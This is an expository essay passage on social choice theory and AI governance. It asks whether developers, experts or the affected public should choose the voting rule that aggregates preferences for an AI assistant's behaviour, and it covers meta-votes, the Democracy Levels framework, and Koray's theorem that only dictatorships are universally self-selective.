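- Union consistency: if the method picks the same rule for two separate groups, it should pick that rule for the groups combined.

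No anonymous method can have all three. Berker and colleagues sketch the proof in slides for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. It needs only six voters, copied enough times to scramble their lower places evenly. In one group, two people put X first and one puts Y first. In the other, two put Z first and one puts Y first. The method must pick plurality for each group, so union consistency requires it to pick plurality alone for the combined group. But every possible ranking is equally common in the combined group, so reversing all the ballots leaves the group unchanged. Reversal symmetry then requires a method that picks plurality to pick veto as well, which contradicts picking plurality alone.

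Aggregation by Consistency does not satisfy union consistency, so it could pick the same rule for American raters and for European raters, but a different one for the two groups together. Berker and colleagues reply that a rule can suit two groups separately without suiting their combination, especially if their opinions follow different patterns. They may be right, but this is again an argument about which property matters less, this time for the method of choosing a rule rather than for the rule itself.

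Berker and colleagues' second theorem concerns monotonicity, the requirement that moving an option up on someone's ballot never moves it down in the result. No anonymous method with reversal symmetry can preserve this property, even if every rule on the menu has it. Changing one ballot may make the method switch rules, and the new rule may rank the option lower. This rarely happened in their experiments. They acknowledge that people who know how the method works might change their ballots in response, which their analysis leaves out.

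### When voting theorists voted

These value judgments would be less of a worry if experts agreed about which properties matter most. There is a little direct evidence on this. *And the loser is... Plurality Voting* (Laslier, 2011) reports a vote at a workshop of voting specialists in Normandy in the summer of 2010 on which rule their town should use to elect its mayor. Participants listed 18 rules, and 22 people cast approval ballots, on which a voter may approve as many options as they like.

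| Approvals (of 22) | Rules |
|---|---|
| 15 | Approval voting |
| 10 | Instant runoff |
| 9 | Copeland |
| 8 | Kemeny |
| 6 | Two-round majority, Coombs |
| 5 | Simpson, majority judgment |
| 4 | Borda |
| 3 | Black |
| 2 | Range voting, Nanson |
| 1 | Leximin, top cycle, uncovered set |
| 0 | Fishburn, untrapped set, plurality |

Approval voting was the only rule that more than half of the participants approved of. Their written comments suggest that they agreed even less than this result implies. Dan Felsenthal ranked approval voting 16th out of 18, two places below plurality, and put range voting last. In range voting, people score each option and the highest average wins. Laslier ranked range voting first and plurality last.

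Laslier thinks that if 49 percent of people strongly prefer one option and 51 percent slightly prefer another, the first is the better collective choice. Felsenthal thinks that the majority should prevail, and that comparing the strength of different people's preferences is both impossible and unacceptable. Both know the theorems and neither made a mathematical error, so more expertise would not resolve their disagreement. An AI developer who asked each for advice would get opposite answers, and the difference would matter in a case like the Pell Grant chatbot, where most users gained a little and a few lost a lot.

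The vote was improvised and provides only limited evidence. Some participants were thinking of a large electorate and others of a city council. Nicolaus Tideman thought approval ballots were a reasonable way to learn the general level of support for each rule, but not to decide which rule is best. A rule suited to electing a mayor from a handful of candidates may also be a poor way to rank thousands of machine-written answers.

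The vote also shows how much depends on who convenes the experts. Fuad Aleskerov remarked that he knew of more than 30 rules that could have gone on the board. Ranked pairs, one of the three rules applied to the 23 ballots earlier, was not among the 18 that did. Opinions also clustered, with five of the six people who approved two-round majority also approving instant runoff, compared with only two of the nine who approved Copeland. A company that chose its advisers from one cluster could roughly predict their recommendation, even if it was sincere and well argued. Expertise in voting rules does not determine who should choose the experts, the list of rules and the method of deciding between them.

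### Excluding bad rules

William Zwicker, who suggested the vote, doubted that the group would agree on a best rule. He hoped it might agree that plurality was terrible, and nobody approved plurality. This suggests a more modest role for experts, rejecting the bad rules and letting someone else choose among the rest.

Ruling out plurality for chatbots would be sensible. It elects B on the 23 ballots, with nine first places. If the list also contained a rewording of B, and four of those nine people preferred it, A would win with eight, although nobody had changed their mind about whether the assistant should write the essay. But whether plurality works depends on the setting. Nicholas Miller, another participant, thought it worked perfectly well in most US general elections, because they usually have only two serious candidates.

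A theorem from Berker and colleagues supports this division of labor. If every available rule respects unanimous preferences, the result will too, no matter which rule someone picks or how they pick it. The same is true of electing an option that beats every other head to head. Experts can therefore guarantee these properties without making the final choice. Monotonicity can be lost, but only when the choice of rule depends on the ballots, so a chooser can preserve it by committing to a monotonic rule before seeing them.

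Experts should exclude rules sparingly, because an expert can present a preference as a minimum standard. Felsenthal prefers every rule that always elects an option that beats all others head to head, when there is one, to every rule that does not. If he made that a requirement, it would exclude approval voting, which 15 of the 22 specialists approved. Even a well-founded exclusion can affect which outcomes are possible. Excluding plurality would leave all three responses to the essay request possible, since Borda, instant runoff and ranked pairs each select a different one. Excluding rules whose results can change when near-copies of an option are added would remove Borda as well. The reason for that exclusion has nothing to do with abortion or essays, which is a point in its favor, but people who wanted the essay to include the other side's arguments would lose the only one of the three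 rules that selected such a response.

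## The case for a vote of the affected people

Experts can reject bad rules, but choosing among the sound ones requires value judgments on which experts disagree. Supporters of a meta-vote, a vote on which rule to use, think the people affected should make those judgments.

Supporters of a vote argue that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. When people disagree, the aggregation rule determines whose views prevail, so supporters conclude that people should have a say in the rule too.

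Political theorists call the first premise the all-affected principle, and the political scientist Robert Dahl gave a well-known statement of it in 1970. The example of the 23 people and the abortion essay makes the second hard to dispute, because whoever picked the rule had more power over the assistant than any of the 23. The political philosopher Robert Goodin raises the same issue early in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), where he asks whether a democracy should count votes by simple majority or by some other rule.

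Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, give three conditions that strengthen the moral case for handing a decision to the public: it harms or benefits third parties, those people cannot easily opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the expense of a democratic process. The rule behind a widely used chatbot probably meets the first two, since it affects people who never use the system, and users may find it hard to switch when an assistant comes built into their phone or their employer's software. The third is less certain, since a vote on rules would waste money on questions where people mostly agree.

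The argument is also ambiguous about what "a say" means. A company that reads people's suggestions and then does as it likes has given them a say of sorts. Whether that is enough depends on why public involvement matters. If the point is to learn things the company doesn't know, listening is enough. But Ovadya and colleagues also cite reasons such as preventing domination and sharing power in a way that reflects people's moral equality, and those reasons support a binding vote.

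### What voters would be asked

In a direct vote, the ballot would list rules such as Borda, instant runoff and ranked pairs, with a short description and a worked example of each. Voters would pick one or rank them all.

*Axiomatic Choice* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2025) describes a variant that Franz Dietrich proposed in 2005. Each person names a rule, and the option that the most people's rules select wins. Suppose ten of the 23 people name Borda, seven name ranked pairs and six name plurality. If the group just used the most popular rule, Borda, the assistant would write the essay with the other side's arguments. But ranked pairs and plurality both select the plain essay, so it wins by 13 to ten under Dietrich's method.

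This works well for people who only want the result their rule would give. It does not satisfy someone who wants the company to use Borda for every request, because the overall method is not Borda, even when it picks Borda's winner. Abramowitz and Mattei point out that telling that person "we used your rule" would mislead them about what would have happened with other ballots.

Most people have no opinion about the voting rule called ranked pairs, but many would have one about whether a response that beats every other head to head should win. In *Voting by Axioms*, Schmidtlein and Endriss (2023) show how such principles can settle a decision without anyone choosing a rule first. A set of principles "forces" an outcome on some ballots if every rule that satisfies the whole set would select that outcome. Their procedure goes down a ranked list of sets, starting with the most desirable, until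 it reaches one that forces an outcome. They do not say who should rank the principles, so a public vote on the ranking would extend their idea.

The ballot might ask people to rank three principles:

- Unanimity: if everyone prefers one response to another, the assistant should not give the second.
- Head-to-head: if one response beats each of the others in a majority contest, the assistant should give it.
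- Points: the assistant should follow a package of properties that only the Borda count satisfies.

Suppose the public ranks the principles in that order, and the developer applies them one at a time to the 23 ballots. Unanimity excludes nothing, because the 23 people disagree about every pair of responses. The head-to-head principle does not apply, because the majorities form a cycle. The developer then uses the points principle, so the assistant writes the essay with the other side's arguments (C), which has 25 Borda points. Schmidtlein and Endriss note that using only the last two principles amounts to a method Duncan Black proposed in 1958.

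Now suppose one of the four people who ranked the responses A, C, B decides that declining (A) is the worst and switches to C, B, A. The plain essay (B) now beats declining by 12 to 11 and still beats the essay with additions (C) by 13 to 10. Borda would still favor the essay with additions by 26 to 25, but the head-to-head principle now applies, so the assistant writes the plain essay even though the essay with additions gained a first-place ranking.

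Voters could follow that example, but the full procedure is harder to put on a ballot. Several principles can together force an outcome that none of them forces alone, so the list has to rank combinations as well. Ten principles produce 1,023 combinations, too many for anyone to rank. Schmidtlein and Endriss suggest deriving the long list from people's views of single principles, and they sketch two methods, which can produce different orders. One puts every single principle before any pair. The other gives each principle a number, perhaps for how hard it is to persuade someone to accept it, and puts the combination with the lowest total first. In their example, unanimity gets 1, the head-to-head principle 3 and anonymity 5. Unanimity and head-to-head total 4, so the second method puts that pair before anonymity, while the first puts anonymity before the pair. Someone has to choose between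 these methods, because the public's ranking of the three principles doesn't determine which to use.

Abramowitz and Mattei also found that the procedure can choose a response that the public's favorite principle forbids, which would be awkward to explain to the people who had voted. Suppose that on one set of ballots the favorite principle allows only declining, while the runner-up allows either the plain essay or the essay with additions. The favorite principle leaves only one response, so the assistant declines. On another set of ballots, the favorite principle allows either declining or the plain essay, while the runner-up allows only the essay with additions. Because the favorite principle now leaves two responses open, the procedure moves on to the runner-up, and the assistant writes the essay with additions, which the favorite principle forbids.

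Abramowitz and Mattei present this as a counterexample to a claim by Schmidtlein and Endriss. The theorem behind that claim still seems to hold, because it covers only ballots on which the principle in question helps force the outcome. But the practical problem remains, because people who put a principle first would expect the assistant at least not to violate it.

Schmidtlein and Endriss recommend the procedure mainly for fairly small groups choosing among a few options when the stakes are high. It is a poor fit for a chatbot with millions of users and an enormous range of possible answers. A developer could more plausibly hold one vote on principles and use the result to pick a rule.

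The third form is an assembly of randomly selected people who hear from specialists, discuss the question and decide for everyone. Ovadya and colleagues describe such a process as one that takes a remit (the question to answer) and a population to represent, and returns a decision. Some citizens' assemblies have recommended voting rules for public elections. For an AI system, the final ballot might ask members to accept or reject a single proposal, such as "use ranked pairs for contested requests and review the choice in two years". Members could help write that proposal, whereas voters in a mass ballot can only choose among the options they are given. The remit matters because an assembly that must choose among three named rules cannot recommend a fourth, or propose that users vote separately on abortion and on medical advice.

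### From advice to control

Each of these votes could bind the developer or only advise it. Ovadya and colleagues' Democracy Levels framework grades this difference on a scale from L0 to L5, inspired by the levels engineers use for self-driving cars.

| Level | What the democratic process does | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Every decision |
| L1 | Gives advice | The question, the timing and what to make of the advice |
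| L2 | Writes a complete decision, which takes effect by default | An amendment or veto, under a procedure or criteria fixed in advance |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision | Whether to hold the process, and on what question |
| L4 | Makes binding decisions whenever a preset condition arises | How the process works and what triggers it |
| L5 | Also decides when and how to use democratic processes | Nothing within the agreed subject area |

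Even binding decisions have limits, since a company cannot carry out one that is illegal, technically impossible or outside the remit.

The company hands over decisions about the process itself only at L5. At L4, the public could write binding rules for each new model on how it may persuade people, but the company could still decide how to select the participants and count their votes. At L5, a system of democratic bodies that check one another makes those choices.

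A developer could put the aggregation rule to a vote without going that far. The framework grades each area of decision separately, so a single binding vote between Borda and ranked pairs would be an L3 process, even though it decides a rule. The developer would still have chosen the options and the date, and it could decline to hold another vote if it disliked the result.

Companies have mostly stayed near the bottom of the scale. Ovadya and colleagues say Anthropic's public constitution arguably moved from L0 to L1. It would have reached L2 if Anthropic had fixed in advance how it would merge, reword and accept or reject the public's statements. A binding commitment to adopt the result could have made it L3. Meta's Community Forums, which gather the views of representative groups on AI, are also L1. Meta's Oversight Board reaches L4 when it rules on individual posts, but its broader policy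 opinions are only advice, and Meta did not design the board to represent the public.

No developer appears to have let the public vote on which aggregation rule to use. Neither Anthropic's consultation nor OpenAI's survey did so, and none of the company projects that Ovadya and colleagues grade reaches L5. Their review dates from 2025, so a vote may have taken place since.

A higher level is not always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn against "blindly moving" upward when participants are uninformed or unrepresentative, or when the process is easy to manipulate, because the company could be bound by a poorly made decision. If a hurried vote picked Borda and nobody had told the voters that near-copies of an answer can change the result, the developer would have to keep a rule that anyone drafting the candidate answers could manipulate. Ovadya and colleagues allow for decisions that bind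 for a set period, such as two years, which would limit the damage.

Under L5, the public could hand control of an AI system's rules back to the developer during a security crisis and then have trouble recovering it. Crooked Timber's blog essay *Two Risks for Second-Order Democracy* (2013) describes a similar risk for a people with the power to choose its own institutions. Under military threat, they might vote to suspend ordinary democracy for a while, knowing that the temporary dictator may refuse to leave. A meta-vote with no limits would let the public take this kind of risk, though they might reasonably judge it worth taking.

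### Votes at every stage of development

The Democracy Levels measure how much power people have but don't specify which decisions they should make. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) call for "collective control" at every stage: whether to build a system for a given use, what data to train it on, how to label the data, which architecture and objectives to use, which values to instill, when to release it and how to adjust it afterward.

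They match many of these stages to a kind of vote that theorists have already studied. Writing a constitution becomes an election with several winners, in which the candidates are values. Setting a numerical limit calls for something like the median, the middle proposal. If five people suggest maximum error rates of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 percent for a system that screens job applicants, the median is 3 and the average is 4. If the last person demands 50 instead, the median stays at 3 while the average rises to 12. The median is a sensible choice, but it is one more aggregation rule somebody has to choose. Collective control at every stage would need many such rules, so it would matter more who picks them, and a separate meta-vote on each would be less practical.

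The developer keeps a large role in this proposal. Bachmann and colleagues treat the AI system itself as an aggregation rule, a function f that takes a user's request X and the stated preferences P₁ to Pₙ of n stakeholders and returns an answer Y:

Y = f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ)

In the model, the stakeholders supply the preferences. They include everyone the system affects, and may include the public at large. Developers are not stakeholders because they "ultimately decide on what exactly the function f should look like", where f is the rule that turns those preferences into AI behavior.

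That is best read as a description of who controls AI systems today. Elsewhere Bachmann and colleagues argue that the public should decide how much weight each group's preferences get at each stage, perhaps through a deliberative council advised by experts. They fear that companies will otherwise use technical arguments to override what people want. Those weights are part of the aggregation rule, so the public would choose some of it. But the proposal deliberately stops short of designing institutions and does not say what would make a company follow the council's decision, so the council could fall almost anywhere from L1 to L5.

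Based on the model, an auditor could check on the developer by running the system once with people's stated preferences and once without them. If everyone prefers the answer the system gives without their preferences, their input has made things worse, and the developer would have to explain why.

### Would voters understand the choice?

Few people have ever compared voting rules, so they might choose badly. Ovadya and colleagues partly accept this objection, agreeing that non-experts should not make technical decisions, just as nobody wants a diagnosis from someone without medical training. But they argue that many decisions about AI depend on values, and that citizens' assemblies have handled similarly complex problems with the help of teaching and expert advice.

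In choosing a rule, anyone can form a view on whether a few people's strong objection should outweigh a mild preference held by many. It takes more study to see that Borda rewards near-copies, or to decide how much that matters. Schmidtlein and Endriss expect people to accept the unanimity principle more readily than cancellation, which requires all the options to tie whenever every head-to-head contest is a tie. Yet cancellation belongs to the standard set of properties that only Borda satisfies in full, so a voter who supports the points principle also endorses cancellation, probably without knowing it.

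The reply therefore works better for a meta-vote held in an assembly than for one held inside an app. Assembly members can spend several days on near-copies and cycles, but millions of app users will give the ballot a few minutes, and the wording of the descriptions could easily decide the result. Bachmann and colleagues regard meaningful participation by non-experts as an unsolved problem. They suggest that advocacy groups or regulators with technical knowledge could represent the public where necessary, but those bodies would then be choosing the rule, and much of the case for experts would apply again.

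### Who counts as affected?

A vote of the affected people needs a list of them, and no agreed list exists for an AI system used around the world. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. *Defining the demos* (2012) observes that until recently few advocates of democracy had much to say about who belongs to the people that should rule.

In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, Goodin objects to the word "boundary" because he argues that it suggests lines on a map, as though the main question about voters were where they live. Location is a poor guide to who is affected by AI. Anthropic consulted adults in the United States and OpenAI surveyed people in 19 countries, but their models have users in many other places. A list of users wouldn't be enough either, because it would leave out people such as a job applicant whom an employer rejects on a chatbot's advice.

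One answer is to include everybody. Goodin (2011) argues in *Democratically Binding* that in an ideal world, democracy could justifiably give everyone a vote, but not on every matter. A worldwide ballot on aggregation rules is unrealistic, but a vote by a random sample of the world's people might be feasible. Ovadya and colleagues favor randomly selected assemblies partly because they can work across borders and in places without good population records.

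Counting everyone equally raises a different worry, since most people in such a sample would have little at stake. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle, and the weighting of votes*, would weight each person's vote by how much the decision affects them. In the Pell Grant example, an equal vote is 80 to 20 in favor of dropping the information about the grant. If each vote in the majority counts as one and each vote in the minority counts as ten, to reflect their stakes, the poorer customers win by 200 to 80.

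Weighting votes by how much each person is affected is appealing for a single decision about a single behavior. It is harder to do in a vote on the rule itself, because the rule will govern millions of later requests, each affecting different people to different degrees. Nobody can know those stakes in advance, and they depend partly on which rule wins. Somebody would have to estimate them, and would gain considerable influence over the result. Weighted voting also gives up anonymity, the requirement that the result not depend on who cast which vote.

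A small electorate may be hard to widen later, even if starting with one seems more practical, because people who already have a vote have little reason to share it. Goodin opens a chapter in *Empowering Affected Interests* (2024) by observing that every new voter dilutes the power of the existing ones. If a company first gave the vote to paying subscribers, they might not extend it to anyone else.

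The developer and the experts also decide on behalf of people they cannot list, so this difficulty does not favor either of them. But the organizers of a meta-vote should say whom they asked and be cautious about claiming that the result represents everyone affected.

### Who sets up the first vote?

Baum's point about women's suffrage also applies to a meta-vote. Before the vote can begin, someone has to decide who may vote, which rules voters can choose from and how to count the ballots. Critics conclude that a meta-vote does not really give the choice to the affected people, because the organizers have already made part of it.

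The organizers keep that part, but it need not be large or permanent. A developer can pay for an assembly while an independent body draws the sample and runs the sessions, which Ovadya and colleagues recommend partly to prevent fraud. The independent body still makes choices, but it has less to gain from them than the developer does. An L5 system can also later change its procedures and who can vote, though existing voters' reluctance to admit new ones suggests that early choices will tend to last.

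The method for counting the meta-vote is harder to delegate than the sample or the schedule, because the voters are choosing among counting methods. If people's rankings of Borda, instant runoff and ranked pairs formed a cycle, as the 23 people's rankings of the three responses did, the winner could depend on the method used to count them.

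## Can the rule used in a meta-vote justify itself?

Organizers who don't want to impose a counting method on a meta-vote could count it with one of the rules on the ballot. If they used Borda and it won, its supporters could say that nobody had forced it on the voters. But if ranked pairs won the Borda count, Borda's supporters would struggle to justify continuing to use Borda.

Koray (2000), in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems*, turned this idea into a formal test and called rules that pass it "self-selective". He proved that the only rules that meet two mild conditions and always pass are dictatorships.

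### How the test works

The test assumes that people care only about results, so someone who wants the assistant to decline will favor whichever rule makes it decline. A person's ranking of the possible responses therefore determines their ranking of the rules, called their induced preference over rules.

In the example of the 23 people and the abortion essay, instant runoff makes the assistant decline (A), ranked pairs makes it write the plain essay (B), and Borda makes it add the other side's arguments (C). Replacing each response with the rule that leads to it gives the ballots for a meta-vote:

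| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Instant runoff | Ranked pairs | Borda |
| 4 | Instant runoff | Borda | Ranked pairs |
| 9 | Ranked pairs | Borda | Instant runoff |
| 4 | Borda | Instant runoff | Ranked pairs |
| 2 | Borda | Ranked pairs | Instant runoff |

With this menu, a rule passes if it wins when the organizers use it to count these ballots. All three rules pass, and the counts are the same as those used to pick the responses.

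This had to happen, because the table is the original profile with the names changed, and all three rules are neutral, meaning that the names of the options don't affect the result. Neutrality also allows a rule for choosing responses to choose among rules. A rule that gave special protection to "decline" would have no instructions for a ballot that listed Borda and instant runoff.

*Self-selective social choice functions* (Koray and Slinko, 2008) gives a similar example with 19 voters, in which four rules pick four different options and each rule then picks itself. In such cases, passing the test gives no reason to prefer one rule to another. People who disagreed about the assistant's behavior now disagree about the rule in the same way, and each side can point to a count that it wins.

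### Two rules at a time

The results change when the menu has only two rules. Borda, instant runoff and ranked pairs all reduce to majority voting when there are two options, so they agree on the winner of every pair:

| Menu | Result | Rule that fails its own test |
|---|---|---|
| Borda and instant runoff | Borda wins 15 to 8 | Instant runoff |
| Ranked pairs and Borda | Ranked pairs wins 13 to 10 | Borda |
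| Instant runoff and ranked pairs | Instant runoff wins 12 to 11 | Ranked pairs |

Each rule passed when all the rules were on the menu, but in two-rule votes each loses to one rival by its own count. Two-rule menus avoid any argument about how to count the votes, but they give a great deal of power to whoever chooses the two rules. An organizer who knows the ballots can offer instant runoff against ranked pairs to get the assistant to decline, or ranked pairs against Borda to get the plain essay.

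Putting all three rules to a series of two-way votes doesn't remove this power, because whichever rule the organizer saves for the last vote wins. If Borda first faces instant runoff and the winner then faces ranked pairs, ranked pairs wins. Instant runoff wins if the series starts with ranked pairs against Borda, and Borda wins if it starts with instant runoff against ranked pairs.

*Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* (Hermida-Rivera and Kerman, 2025) points out that nearly all countries that have voted on their voting rule have chosen between only two options. Swiss voters adopted proportional representation in 1918, with 67 percent in favor. New Zealanders replaced first-past-the-post, the electoral version of plurality, with a mixed proportional system in 1993, with 54 percent in favor. In 2011, 68 percent of voters in the United Kingdom chose to keep first-past-the-post rather than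 switch to instant runoff. The British result is strong evidence about those two rules, but it doesn't show how first-past-the-post would have done against proportional representation.

The winner of a two-way vote between rules can also depend on how people rank the options. Hermida-Rivera and Kerman compare plurality and Borda in a society of five people with four options. In their first example, three people rank the options x, y, z, w and two rank them y, z, w, x. Plurality picks x, while Borda picks y because everyone ranks it first or second. Three of the five prefer x to y, so plurality wins the meta-vote and Borda fails to select itself. In their second example, two people put x first, and the other three each have a different favorite and put x last. Everyone whose favorite isn't y ranks it second. Plurality still picks x and Borda still picks y, but three of the five now prefer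 y to x, so Borda wins the meta-vote and plurality fails to select itself.

### When two rules give the same result

People who care only about results are indifferent between rules that pick the same response. Suppose the organizers add plurality to the three-rule menu. On the 23 ballots, plurality and ranked pairs both pick the plain essay, so these people have no reason to rank either rule above the other. But the rules need complete rankings, so someone has to break the ties.

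Koray's test lets each person's ties be broken either way, and a rule passes if it picks itself under at least one combination of tie-breaks. Plurality passes only because the test is this lenient. If all nine people who want the plain essay list plurality first, it beats instant runoff by nine first places to eight. But if five list plurality first and four list ranked pairs first, instant runoff wins with its eight.

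Requiring a rule to win under every combination of tie-breaks would make the test useless. When all 23 people have the same favorite response, every sensible rule picks it, so everyone is indifferent among those rules. The ties could then be broken in any order, and Koray and Slinko note that a rule could pick itself every time only if it ignored the ballots.

Borda fails even the generous version on this four-rule menu. It gets 35 points and instant runoff gets 32, however the ties are broken. Ranked pairs and plurality always split 71 points, so one of them must get at least 36. Borda therefore loses under its own scoring, although it won when plurality was not on the menu.

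The same weakness let a reworded copy of the plain essay change the Borda winner. On these ballots, plurality is a near-copy of ranked pairs, and Borda loses when plurality is added to the menu. An organizer could therefore make Borda lose by adding an ordinary rule, without criticizing Borda.

### Koray's theorem

The theorem covers rules that can handle any finite number of options and always return one winner, so a rule that can produce ties needs a way to break them, such as following a named voter's first choice. Koray also requires the rule to be neutral and unanimous. A unanimous rule picks any option that everyone ranks first.

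He calls a rule universally self-selective if it passes the test for every set of strict rankings and every finite menu of neutral rules that includes it. He proves that, with three or more options, a unanimous and neutral rule is universally self-selective if and only if it is dictatorial, meaning that it always picks the same voter's first choice.

A dictatorship passes the test because the dictator ranks rules by their results, and no rule can give her a better result than the one that always follows her preferences. Another rule can tie with it, but the test allows the tie to be broken in favor of dictatorship.

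The other half of the theorem is harder to prove. The first step is to show that a universally self-selective rule must keep the same winner when a losing option is removed.

Suppose rule F picks C from the 23 ballots, as Borda does, and rule G picks B, as ranked pairs does. Each voter ranks the two rules in the same order as the options they pick, so a vote between F and G is the same as a vote between C and B with A deleted from every ballot. If F passes the test, it picks itself over G. Because F is neutral, the options' labels don't affect its choice, so it must also pick C when C and B are the only options. The same reasoning applies whichever losing options are removed, because each remaining option has some neutral rule that picks it.

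This is independence of irrelevant alternatives, adapted to rules that pick a winner instead of producing a ranking. Borda violates it on these ballots because it picks C from the three responses but B when B and C are the only options.

The second step builds a collective ranking by placing X above Y if F picks X when those are the only two options. These pairwise choices can't form a cycle. Suppose F picked X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. It must pick something when all three are available. If it picks X, then removing Y should leave X the winner, but F picks Z from X and Z. Picking Y or Z leads to the same contradiction with a different loser removed.

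So F produces a proper ranking, and the order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two. If everyone prefers X to Y, F ranks X above Y, because X is everyone's first choice when only those two are left. These are the conditions of Arrow's theorem, so F has a dictator. Koray presents his result as another way to reach Arrow's.

Majority rule can't settle which rule to use. It is the obvious method for choosing between two responses, but on the 23 ballots, for every response, a majority prefers some other response. So whichever response a rule picks, a rival rule could have picked one that most people prefer.

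Restricting meta-votes to two rules at a time doesn't help either. Hermida-Rivera and Kerman prove that a neutral rule that selects itself over any single alternative also selects itself from any larger set of rules. Such a rule would be universally self-selective, so under Koray's conditions it would have to be a dictatorship.

The theorem describes a simpler task than most in AI training. It assumes that voters rank every option and that one option wins, but raters compare only some of the possible answers, and a constitution contains many principles. Halpern and colleagues warn that classical social choice theory misses distinctive features of learning from human feedback. But a meta-vote on a short list of rules is close to the setting Koray studied, even if the winning rule is later used for a more complicated task.

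### The ways out and what they cost

Koray's menus can include rules that no society would consider, such as one that always gives one person their least favorite option. His proof relies on such rules because it needs, for each losing option, a rule that picks it, and there may be no sensible rule that does. Koray and Slinko therefore ask what happens if a society first agrees to exclude bad rules, as experts might do for an AI developer.

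Their main example excludes any rule that can pick a response when everyone prefers the same alternative. They then test a rule against menus drawn from a varied collection of acceptable rules, meaning that for every set of ballots and every response that isn't unanimously worse than another, some rule in the collection picks that response. With three or more voters, the only rules that pass are dictatorships, as before, and Pareto anti-dictatorships. A Pareto anti-dictatorship discards every response that is unanimously worse than another, then picks whichever of the rest one named person likes least.

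On the 23 ballots, the rule would set aside none of the responses, because people disagree about every pair. If the named person were one of the nine who rank the responses B, C, A, the assistant would decline, which is that person's last choice. Koray and Slinko defend the arrangement as one that takes account of everyone's opinion and "does not give anybody an unfair advantage." That is true, but it puts one person at a peculiar disadvantage, and it is hard to imagine a company explaining to its users why this person's least favorite answer should decide what everyone's assistant does.

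Koray and Ünel (2003), in *Characterization of self-selective social choice functions on the tops-only domain*, limit the menu to rules that use only people's first choices, but dictatorship is still the only unanimous and neutral rule that passes the self-selectivity test.

A rule can justify itself more easily when the menu is fixed and has very few rules. If there are exactly three possible responses and the menu contains only ranked pairs and Borda, ranked pairs never loses, barring exact ties. When one response beats both others head to head, ranked pairs picks it, so no majority can prefer Borda's choice. When the majorities form a cycle, the ranked pairs winner loses only to the response that wins the narrowest contest. That response loses its other contest by a larger margin, so its Borda score is below average and Borda can't pick it.

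A developer who likes ranked pairs could use this to stage a meta-vote that the rule was certain to win. The guarantee can fail with four responses, and on the 23 ballots it fails once someone adds instant runoff as the rival. Diss, Louichi and colleagues (2012), among others, have calculated how likely a rule is to select itself from a fixed menu, under assumptions about how people vote.

Limiting people's preferences works better than limiting which rules they can choose between. Suppose there is always one response that beats every other by a majority. Hermida-Rivera and Kerman show that the rule that picks this response is then the only unanimous, neutral and anonymous rule that selects itself in a vote against any rival. A rival that picks a different response loses because most people prefer the first rule's choice.

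The 23 people are closer to this than the cycle suggests. The three responses fall along a spectrum, with declining at one end, the plain essay at the other and the essay with additions in the middle. When everyone has a favorite point on such a spectrum and likes responses less the further they are from it, nobody ranks the middle response last. Here, four of the 23 people do. If those four moved it up to second place, it would beat declining by 15 to 8 and the plain essay by 14 to 9. Ranked pairs would pick it and could not lose a meta-vote. Instant runoff would still eliminate it first and make the assistant decline, so instant runoff would lose to ranked pairs by 15 to 8.

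But nobody can require people to have preferences like these. The four who want the assistant to decline, or failing that to write the essay without additions, have a coherent view. They may think a half-hearted persuasive essay is worse than either a wholehearted one or none. A developer that dropped their ballots to get a self-selective rule would be deciding whose views count in order to make its voting method look better. The most it can reasonably do is check whether any response beats all the others, and rely on this argument only when one does.

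A rule could also be allowed to return more than one winner. Koray and Slinko report that this adds little, since the broadest neutral rule that passes the test is again a version of the one that picks whatever beats everything else. Also, an assistant gives one response to a request, so if the rule returns two, somebody has to choose between them using a method that was not part of the test.

The last possibility is a rule that gives each response a probability of being chosen. In *Self-Equivalent Voting Rules*, Hermida-Rivera (2025) adapts the test to such rules. He requires them to treat all voters equally and all responses equally, to give no chance to a response if everyone prefers the same alternative, and never to lower a response's chances because someone ranks it higher. Only one rule that meets these requirements passes the test, which is to draw a ballot at random and select its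 first choice.

This works because such a lottery is an equal mixture of 23 dictatorships. In a meta-vote, each person can put their own dictatorship first, so drawing one of the new ballots gives every dictatorship a one in 23 chance, which is the mixture the group started with. The method is fair in that each ballot is equally likely to be drawn, but the assistant would decline 35 percent of the time, write the plain essay 39 percent of the time and add the other side's arguments 26 percent of the time. Two people who made the same request could get opposite treatment for no reason either would recognize. Hermida-Rivera concludes that a society that wants these properties and a stable rule must either accept the random draw or use a different rule to decide whether to change its current one.

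### What this means for the three choosers

Because of Koray's theorem, supporters of a meta-vote can't defend their counting rule by claiming that it would win under its own count no matter what the alternatives were. They have to give another reason, such as that it protects minorities or is easy to understand.

The theorem doesn't show that developers or experts would choose better. A developer that always followed its own first choice would pass the test, because the rule "do what the developer wants" always gives the developer the result it likes best. Koray and Slinko show that if Koray's unanimity condition is dropped, a rule that always picks one person's least favorite option passes too. These rules are among the worst ways to combine 23 people's views, yet they pass a test that Borda, instant runoff and ranked pairs all fail, so the test is no guide to who should choose.

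The theorem also applies to experts whenever a panel of them has to vote. When the voting theorists in Normandy compared rules by approval ballot, approval voting won, but we can't tell from those ballots whether it would also have won under a Borda count or an instant runoff. An expert who works from axioms instead of votes avoids that problem but still has to judge which axioms matter more, and nobody voted on that judgment.

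Voting on how to count the meta-vote would not settle the matter if people still care only about results. The 23 people would rank the three rules the same way again, and each rule would again win when it was used to count the votes. The same would happen at every further level. A menu of only two of these rules would avoid the problem, because both decide a two-way vote by majority, but somebody would still have to choose the two.

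More voting therefore can't end the regress, and at some point people have to accept a method for reasons other than having voted for it. The same is true when a developer chooses the rule, since no vote gave the developer that role, and when experts choose it, since somebody had to appoint them. The regress is a problem for anyone who thinks only a vote can justify a decision, but it isn't a reason to prefer someone who would choose the rule without holding a vote.

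Rule picking rules avoid part of this difficulty because they don't ask people to rank rules. Berker and colleagues pick a rule directly from people's rankings of the options. But they also observe that a method for picking rules, combined with its menu of rules, is itself an aggregation rule, since it turns ballots into a collective ranking. Someone must still choose that combined rule.

A meta-vote among people who care only about results has the same structure. When the 23 people know which of the three responses each of the three rules produces, choosing a rule is just a longer way of choosing a response. The meta-vote adds no information to the first ballots, so it can't resolve a disagreement they left open.

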